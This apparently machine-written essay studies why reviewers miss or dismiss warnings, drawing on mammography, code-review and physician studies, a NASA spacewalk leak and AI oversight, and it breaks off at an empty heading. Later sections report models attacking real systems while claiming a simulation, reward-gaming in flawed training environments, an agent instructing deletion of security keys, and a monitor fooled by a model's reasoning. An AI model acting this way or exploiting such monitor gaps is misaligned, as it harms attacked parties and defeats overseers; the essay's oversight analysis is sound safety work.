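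In an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI program or another radiologist. They dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a radiologist. The AI read first in about half of the cases, so the 13 were roughly 8% of its correct flags.

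Ambiguity probably played a large part in these dismissals too, since the cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Sossavi and colleagues also suggest that false flags had overloaded the radiologists, or that the AI had drawn its boxes too large or too small. Distrust of AI is not a good explanation, because the researchers had concealed who the first reader was in six of the 13 cases.

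Panels dismiss radiologists' suspicions as well. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examines cancers found between screenings in a Swiss programme. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed and discussed an abnormality at the previous screening. Of all the cases, they had investigated 13.5% further without finding cancer and closed 12.6%, about one in eight, without more tests. The programme's radiologists normally discuss about 10% of all mammograms, so some of these abnormalities probably had nothing to do with the later cancer.

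Even if radiologists overrule some correct findings, AI can improve screening overall. In a randomised Swedish trial of 105,915 women, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

### When people rely on the machine too much

People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, when they accept a machine's wrong advice or overlook what it leaves unmarked. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), tested this with volunteers who had learned to recognise one type of cancer. In one experiment, 24 people searched for it in mammograms, some of which had a red box standing in for a CAD prompt. The experimenters told them that the box would probably contain any cancer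 present, but could be wrong or absent.

When 2% of the images contained the cancer, the volunteers missed 5.6% of cancers inside a box, 14.8% when the box was in the wrong place, and 25.8% when there was no box. A different group had missed only 10.2% in an earlier experiment without boxes. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment with boxes had five times as many low-prevalence trials and people may have tired. Still, the volunteers seem to have taken the absence of a box as a sign that the image was normal. They cleared normal images in about 0.67 seconds when there was no box and 0.75 seconds when there was one.

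The same experiment suggests that false prompts alone don't make people ignore correct ones. Only 60 of the 1,250 boxes in the 2% condition, about one in 20, contained a cancer, yet the volunteers rarely overlooked those 60. The cancer was easy to recognise once they looked at it, so even a strict criterion would have made them miss few. Nishikawa's radiologists probably ignored so many more correct prompts because they faced both many false prompts and ambiguous cancers.

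Ambiguity can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers searched for a range of masses instead of one familiar cancer. When 2% of the images contained a mass, they reported a mass in 47% of the normal images with a box and 32% of those without. In the experiment with one familiar cancer, both figures were below 3%. A later experiment with a range of masses produced far fewer false alarms, 11% with a box and 7% without, so the size of the effect varies widely.

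In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, trained radiologists acting as second readers left in place 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms, about half. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. This may have been healthy scepticism, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. They corrected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The high share of women with cancer in the experiment may also have made the second readers readier to accept a flag than they would be in a clinic.

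When radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD), gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones can cancel out, so the overall detection rate can hide the software's effect. Patient Care describes a 2006 study in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they found 62% with CAD and 63.2% without it, but CAD had a different effect on visible masses that it had marked.

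### Which mistake to expect from reviewers

Reviewers seem most likely to ignore a correct flag when they have already formed a view, have seen many false flags, and can find a plausible innocent explanation for the sign. They are more likely to accept a wrong flag, or to neglect unmarked material, when the flag is there from the start and they lack the skill to judge the evidence themselves. They should also accept flags more readily when a high share of the problems are real. Few of these studies varied one condition at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. The radiologists who dismissed 13 correct AI flags also kept half of the false alarms, which shows that the two mistakes can occur together.

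Reviewers of AI transcripts, like Kunar's volunteers, see the monitor's flag before they have formed their own view. But they know that most flagged actions are harmless, and a strange command is usually harder to interpret than a familiar cancer. They will probably dismiss some correct flags on ambiguous actions and overlook problems the monitor missed elsewhere in the same transcript. A company could measure both errors by planting some transcripts in which the monitor has flagged the harmful action and others in which it has flagged a harmless line and missed the harmful action.

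## Experiments with people reviewing the work of AI agents

In an experiment that followed programmers step by step, most of those who missed a mistake in an AI agent's code never ran a test that would have exposed it. This suggests that programmers who miss such mistakes have seldom explained them away.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the researchers' checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The programmers could submit only code that passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

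One task was to add up each member's charges, but the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers have results for 71 silent-defect tasks. The programmers fixed 28 of the defects and handed in the other 43.

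| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect from a targeted check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

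In 35 tasks, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect, but misread it in five of them. Of the 43 failures, only these five (12%) are visible candidates for explaining away. Even these may not all qualify, because Dissanayake and colleagues do not report what the programmers took the evidence to mean. In 34 of the failures, the programmer never produced the evidence, which in radiology's terms looks more like a perceptual error than an interpretive one.

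Some dismissals may be missing from the records, however. A programmer who read the faulty line, found it odd and assumed it was right would be counted among those who made only general checks. Smart glasses recorded where people looked, but their eye movements did not differ reliably between the defects they fixed and those they missed.

Programmers did something beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many treated weak evidence as proof. One recalled running the example tests and the supplied checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code, which is not an independent check.

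The programmers' confidence ratings gave almost no indication that they had failed to fix a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of defects fixed ranged from one in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. A company that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of these defects.

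People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. The ratings averaged 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. Programmers also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. They weren't typing for about 62% of the time when they fixed a defect and 43% when they missed one, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes would therefore be a poor way to measure careful review.

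The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### What happens after people learn of a failure

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed each programmer how their code had performed. The programmers then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They did not check more often, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One said that learning of a failure had made them suspect a trap. These results give some support to the idea that reviewers catch more problems after hearing about their misses. But every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

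A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

The drop is suspiciously large. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure sharpened their attention and the effect then wore off, their fix rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the gap.

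### A better display that did not catch more errors

A web agent leaves a long record of the pages it visited and the steps it took, and people who want to check its answer have to work through that record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses websites for its user.

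In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

Some participants noticed a warning sign and dismissed it. One saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Two others raised concerns and then decided not to check. The quoted participant was not strictly explaining the sign away, because they offered no ordinary cause for it.

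The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked each claim to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. The three designs were used with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how hard the errors were to find.

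Half the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A sensible plan is some evidence of a correct answer, but an agent can follow one and still misread a page. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which may be because it made the plan more prominent than the individual steps.

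For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants judged finished runs with this display and with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
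| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary display.

With so few participants, the gain in speed is uncertain, and the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from no effect. But the ticks are a plausible cause of misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants then saw the agent's claim twice, once in the record and once as a tick that seemed to confirm it. Anthropic's trial monitor had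 a similar weakness, since it accepted a model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Physicians checking drafted messages

Experts also miss planted errors. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

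The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts, on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one caught all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Like the programmers who reran the supplied example, these physicians did some work but missed the problem. The study does not show whether they overlooked the child's symptoms or explained them away, noticing them but accepting the stomach bug as the cause.

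Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This explanation fits the laboratory work on rare targets, but the study did not test it, since no comparison group saw faulty drafts more often. The study also had no group writing replies without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own.

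### How an AI reviewer responds to a stated error rate

AI models now do much of the first review, and researchers can tell them how common errors are and count exactly what they check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, starts from a theory of how long a reviewer should keep looking. Suppose an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of not having found it yet falls exponentially. If the reviewer believes that a share q of drafts contains an error, the best time to spend is

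V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

c is the number of minutes lost when an error gets through, and R is the number needed to repair one. Below q†, checking is not worthwhile. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, then q† is about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will let an error through in 0.85% of them. A reviewer who wrongly believes the rate is 1% will stop after about 50 seconds and let an error through in about 8.5%.

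Lijo tested the theory on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the true figures one at a time. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and an undetected error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

The model checked more when it was told that errors were more common, but it mostly checked either every figure or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them.

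Lijo then planted errors in 12 of 40 briefs, a rate of 30%. When the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 errors got through. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified but did not check anything.

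The model's decision was reasonable given the 3% error rate it had been told. At that rate, skipping the checks loses an expected 18 minutes per brief, while making them all takes 27. The mistake came from the stated rate, which was false. That rate affected only how much the model checked, not how it interpreted what it found. Across all three conditions, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a figure that exposed one. The 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it had not looked up such a figure.

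The experiment clearly shows that expecting few errors can cause a reviewer to miss some without explaining any away. But the task left little room for innocent explanations, since a figure either matches the company's filing or does not. The experiment is also weak evidence about how people would behave, because it involved only one model, which was following costs written into its prompt.

### What model judges fail to notice is missing

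A reviewer who reads everything can still fail to notice that something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as judges that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. The researchers had removed a fact, such as an allergy, from some notes and added or altered one in others. They tried eight versions of the judge, varying what it had to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

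The judges scored each flawed note and its correct twin separately. When the flaw was a false statement, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the judge no text to compare with the transcript.

Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more suspicious. In one version, it flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, up from about 10%, but it also flagged 32% of complete notes, up from 9%. d′ rose from roughly 0 to 0.2, so nearly all of the change was in the criterion, meaning how readily the judge flagged any note.

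Replacing the open question with a list of smaller ones worked better. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the omissions, with false alarms on 3% of complete notes, and another caught 37%, with false alarms on 6%. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, a large improvement, but the second version still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions.

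An AI agent's transcript can have the same kind of gap, such as when the agent skips a required safety test or leaves a failure out of its final report. A monitor that checks only for anything suspicious may then have nothing to flag. People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. This is only weak evidence, because the study used four errors and 20 physicians.

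### Planted mistakes and real misbehaviour

Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 AI models review computer hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs that AI models had introduced, but only 9 of 504 planted in the same designs, probably because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a natural one sits in code that a model generated to look right. Lijo had also hoped to compare the two, but the model that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140 of them.

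Errors were also far more common in these experiments than serious misbehaviour is in practice. A third of the programmers' tasks contained a silent defect, half of the answers in the third display study were wrong, and four of the physicians' 18 drafts were faulty. Given the low-prevalence effect, reviewers of real transcripts will probably miss a larger share of problems than these participants did. But one programmer admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low stakes, and someone investigating a possible break-in might try harder. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

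The tasks were also short. A programmer could read a whole function in a few minutes, but nobody could read the transcript of a day-long run that quickly. And code that ignores refunds is wrong whatever the reason for it, while whether an agent's strange command is wrong often depends on why the agent ran it.

The programmers also had to find the evidence themselves, which is why explaining it away accounts for so few of their failures. When a monitor flags the right line, the reviewer only has to interpret it. Programmers misread the evidence in five of the 35 tasks where they had produced it (14%), which is the more relevant figure for such a reviewer. The rate is probably higher in AI review, because an unexpected network connection has many more innocent explanations than a total that should be zero but isn't.

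## Recorded cases of warnings dismissed as noise

Most of the people who missed errors in AI agents' work had never produced the evidence that would have exposed those errors. Accident investigators sometimes find that people did have the evidence but attributed it to an ordinary cause. One of the best-documented examples comes from spaceflight.

### Water in an astronaut's helmet

On July 9, 2013, the astronaut Luca Parmitano finished his first spacewalk outside the International Space Station, and the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet when they took it off. According to NASA's mishap report, completed that December, his partner Chris Cassidy had seen no water when they were face to face at the airlock hatch. The crew concluded that the water had entered the helmet while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward at the time, so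 he could have pressed on the drink bag inside his suit and held its valve open with his chin. Mission control accepted this explanation. The crew fitted a new drink bag for the next spacewalk, and nobody mentioned the water at either briefing for that spacewalk.

Thirty-eight minutes into that spacewalk, on July 16, an alarm showed that the carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit had failed. Six minutes later he felt water on the back of his head. His first report, quoted in NASA's history of the spacewalk, included the comment "I don't think it's leaked from my [drink] bag." Several people on the ground asked whether the bag had leaked. The water kept increasing, and 23 minutes after his first report, mission control called off the spacewalk. On the way back, water got into his radio and covered his eyes, nose and ears, and he had to feel his way along his safety tether. Hansen (2019),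 who chaired the investigation, says in *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* that staff on the ground did not know how much danger he had been in until a debriefing several hours later, and puts the water in the helmet at almost 1.4 litres.

The drink bag had not leaked on either day. Mineral debris had blocked holes in the suit's water separator, a spinning drum that removes moisture from the circulating air, and water had spilled into the ventilation system.

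After the first spacewalk, the crew and mission control explained the water away by blaming the drink bag without checking it. The day after the second, the crew filled and pressurised the bag and found no leak. They also refilled the suit's water tank, which took 1.75 litres, matching the water in the helmet plus the suit's normal use. A leak test on July 9, after the first spacewalk, could not have ruled out the bag, since a valve held open by accident would show no damage. Measuring the refill might have, although a six-hour spacewalk uses more water, so the missing half-litre would have been harder to notice.

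The wrong explanation also made the second leak look less dangerous. A drink bag holds about a litre, and Parmitano drank what was left in his, so a leak from it would soon have stopped. But the suit's life-support pack held more than four litres of water.

Staff from operations, engineering and safety could all have challenged the explanation that a drink bag had leaked, and none did. Their agreement added little evidence, because they were all relying on the crew's account. Some thought that raising the question would start a long formal investigation, which would take time from preparations for the next spacewalk and probably find nothing. In signal detection terms, they set a higher threshold for raising an alarm because they expected a false one to waste so much time. The investigators say that a short risk assessment might have been enough. They also found that spacewalk staff generally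 believed that drink bags leak, but they could not find a clear reason for this belief.

### How a fault comes to seem normal

NASA's investigators blame part of the error on normalization of deviance, in which people get used to equipment working abnormally because it has not yet done serious harm. Small amounts of water had entered helmets before, and staff called one suit, number 3005, the "wet" one. They knew that water could carry anti-fogging soap into an astronaut's eyes or fog the visor, but they accepted the water because nothing worse had happened. When Parmitano reported water, they discussed sore eyes and poor visibility.

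The team had also got used to failures of the carbon dioxide sensor. Moisture often made these sensors fail, almost always near the end of a long spacewalk. Most of the team correctly thought that moisture had caused this failure too, but they overlooked how early it happened. The sensor had failed after only 38 minutes because there was far more water than usual.

Normalization of deviance is hard to tell apart from learning by experience, since a series of harmless leaks is evidence that leaks are harmless. But that evidence is weaker than it feels. Even if 14% of leaks were dangerous, there would be about a 5% chance that 20 in a row did no harm. The earlier leaks were also mostly small, so they were a poor guide to the danger of half a litre of water.

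People blamed the drink bag partly because they were used to leaks, but also because they did not know that a leak from the suit could flood the helmet. NASA's list of possible suit failures included several that could send water towards the helmet. One entry mentioned up to ten pounds of water, about 4.5 litres, but listed the consequence as a fogged visor. In ground tests, that much water had stalled the suit's fan, so engineers expected a large leak to stop the fan before it could flood the helmet. They now think that in weightlessness the water clung to the walls of the fan housing and passed through. Even people who treated every leak as abnormal might therefore have blamed the drink bag.

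### Training environments that reviewers cleared

AI developers train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. In some, a model can earn a high score by cheating, and in others it can succeed only by cheating. Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Its automated monitors flag environments that may be flawed, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and that flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

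By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. For about a month starting in April, it stopped all changes to the environments it was using and rebuilt its review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it put the flagged ones back only after repairs.

Anthropic does not disclose how many flags its reviewers dismissed, how many of those dismissals were wrong, or what reasons the reviewers gave. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were careless. Suppose the monitors raised 1,000 flags, of which 200 were correct, and reviewers dismissed 700, including 20 of the correct ones. About 3% of the dismissals would be wrong, and reviewers would have let through 10% of the flawed environments that the monitors caught. If the 700 had included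 100 correct flags, reviewers would have let through half of those environments, and the phrase "in some cases" would still be accurate.

The 10% figure suggests that rarity was not the main problem, since flawed environments were far more common than break-ins. Overwork is a more likely explanation, because each flag needed a person's decision and problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. False alarms may also have contributed, since Anthropic is trying to make its monitors more precise as well as tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. But the company does not say whether the reviewers checked the environments and misjudged them or assumed that the monitor was wrong.

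Anthropic suspects that its imperfect screening contributed to the break-ins by its models. To test the effect of flawed environments, it trained a Claude Opus model on 80 of them. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a model trained this way attacked in 38% of runs, while the company's production models never did. Training on many flawed environments can thus make a model dangerous. The experiment does not show that the environments the reviewers wrongly cleared had this effect, because ordinary training would have mixed them with many sound ones.

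### When staff took a model at its word

In July 2026, Anthropic's staff attributed three of the break-ins to the models' apparent belief that their real targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this account in September.

The three models had reasoned differently. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full copy of the internet. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

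Mythos 5 made much the same mistake as the people who blamed the drink bag. It wrote that the bot protection on PyPI, the software repository, "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed its malicious package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. It never systematically tested these assumptions.

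To measure this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the other 27%.

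The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic put the question directly to the copies, but in the incident it counted only what the model wrote unprompted. The copies also had not seen the original instructions, which said there was no internet access. Those instructions gave the model good reason to doubt at first that it was on the real internet, but it should not have doubted this for long. Even if it had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, seven independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet, would have made the real internet more likely. The clues in the run, which lasted more than 1,800 actions, were not independent, because a convincing replica could have produced many of them, but the model never checked whether it was in one.

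The staff made a different mistake from the model, taking what it wrote about its surroundings as the reason for what it did. Later reruns were evidence against this. Some started where the model was about to commit to uploading the package. In these, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model said it was real, or at least hedged, from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the upload in about 45% of these reruns, with or without the added evidence.

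Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it immediately 90% of the time when given just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Even when the model gave up its original route because of unambiguous proof that the internet was real, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

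The company says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own words. It could have disclosed them just as quickly and left the models' behaviour unexplained, which Chinn and Brewer call abeyance.

### A monitor that accepted the same explanation

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught them. One was an offline monitor, in which a Claude model reads transcripts afterward and flags some of them, and a second filter narrows down the flags. Another was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent takes it.

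| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not given | Would probably have missed the incident |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |

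The offline monitor flagged only 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It judged the actions permitted because of the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The monitor could evidently recognise the attack, much as the separate copies of Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet.

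Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would not have worked in every case, because an agent's reasoning can contain the only clear admission of harm as well as a false excuse. The research model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was doing, and the monitor flagged the incident because of those remarks. It flagged nothing in the actions and results, which Anthropic suggests may not have made it clear that anyone had been harmed.

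Anthropic thinks the auto-mode classifier did worst on the research model because that run looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block. This exemption is sensible, because without it the classifier would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. But it also gives the classifier, in advance, an innocent explanation for warning signs, just as the belief that drink bags leak gave one to mission control.

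### What monitoring figures leave out

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of sessions in which its staff used coding agents, and that about 1,000 of them, fewer than one in 10,000, had triggered alerts of moderate severity. The monitor, OpenAI's own model GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read the agent's reasoning and everything it saw and did. OpenAI sent cases of higher severity to human reviewers within 30 minutes, and said that it had not yet found any real sabotage or scheming.

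These figures describe what the monitor flagged, so they cannot show how often people wrongly dismissed an alert or how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had caught everything its employees reported on their own, along with other behaviour they had not reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss subtle misbehaviour.

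A flag can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on what happened. In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually replied with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder that holds security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. Confusion is a plausible innocent cause, but a reviewer has no simple way to check for it, whereas they could check for a software glitch or a mock email service.

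In October 2026, the outside evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggests, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

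Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not re-examine the flags that Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change before publication. Readers still cannot judge the withheld examples for themselves. The review gives reason to doubt the monitoring as a whole, but it does not measure how well the human reviewers perform.

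### What cases with a bad outcome can prove

A single well-investigated case can prove that a kind of error happens. Parmitano's colleagues were highly trained, knew him and had strong reasons to protect him, yet they explained away at least half a litre of water in his helmet. A company therefore cannot assume that expertise and good intentions will keep its own reviewers from making the same error. Such cases can also reveal causes that an experimenter might not think to test, such as reluctance to start a burdensome investigation.

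Such cases cannot show how often people dismiss real warnings. Investigators start from an accident and look for earlier signs of it, and they usually find some. They have much less reason to count similar signs that weren't followed by an accident. According to NASA's report, in August 2010 suit 3005 had a golf-ball-sized blob of water in its helmet and a failed carbon dioxide sensor, the same two signs that preceded the emergency in 2013. That suit was still passing its tests three years later. Someone who knew only about Parmitano's spacewalk might think the two signs together always meant serious danger.

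A single accident also cannot show which of its causes mattered most. NASA's investigators count an organisational factor as a root cause if it contributed to the accident and changing it would have prevented the outcome. By this standard they found five root causes, and 19 intermediate ones. All of them may have been necessary, but many were probably also present on spacewalks where nothing went wrong. Researchers would have to compare teams under time pressure with similar teams that were not to find out how much it increases the risk of wrongly dismissing a warning.

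Hindsight affects these investigations too. NASA's investigators acknowledge that the second spacewalk was clearly a mistake only in hindsight, and they say the ground team performed admirably during the emergency, given what it knew. But they had to judge the decisions made after the first spacewalk knowing what the water had meant.

At AI companies, as elsewhere, warnings that staff take seriously are less likely to become well known, because no accident follows. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Rather than dismissing this as a harmless quirk, they treated it as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, and discarded three days of work. The company mentioned this in passing while explaining its later incidents, and many similar decisions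 may be unpublished.

To estimate how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags, a company would have to re-examine a random sample of the dismissals or, as GovAI proposes, plant synthetic attacks among the real transcripts. A random sample would have to be large, because if one dismissed flag in 1,000 pointed to a real problem, a sample of 100 would contain no such flags about 90% of the time.

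## Trials of changing what reviewers see

Planting synthetic attacks among real transcripts can measure how often reviewers miss problems. It might also make them miss fewer, because people demand less evidence before reporting a target when targets are more common. Psychologists have tested this idea on students and airport screeners, and have also tried changing the feedback people get and the form of their answers.

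### A burst of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. The successful remedy was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, with targets in half of the images. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing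 to report a target.

In 2013 Wolfe and three colleagues showed newly trained airport screeners a burst of high-prevalence images. According to Chen and Howe, the screeners became readier to report a threat, both during the burst and in the low-prevalence images that followed. Their sensitivity (d′) rose too. A burst did the same for cytologists. But people have had more practice by the time they see the later images, which could explain part of the gain.

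It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen trials. This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 result. If the ten bursts were evenly spaced, there were about 100 low-prevalence images between bursts, and people should have gone back to missing rare targets for much of that time. The difference may depend on whether people learn that targets have become rare again. In the blood-cell experiment described earlier, novices kept a strict criterion for at least 120 trials after their feedback stopped, even though blast cells had become common. A lenient criterion might last as long without feedback. But AI reviewers who keep hearing that their escalations were false alarms would probably become strict again quickly.

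### Test cases scattered through the work

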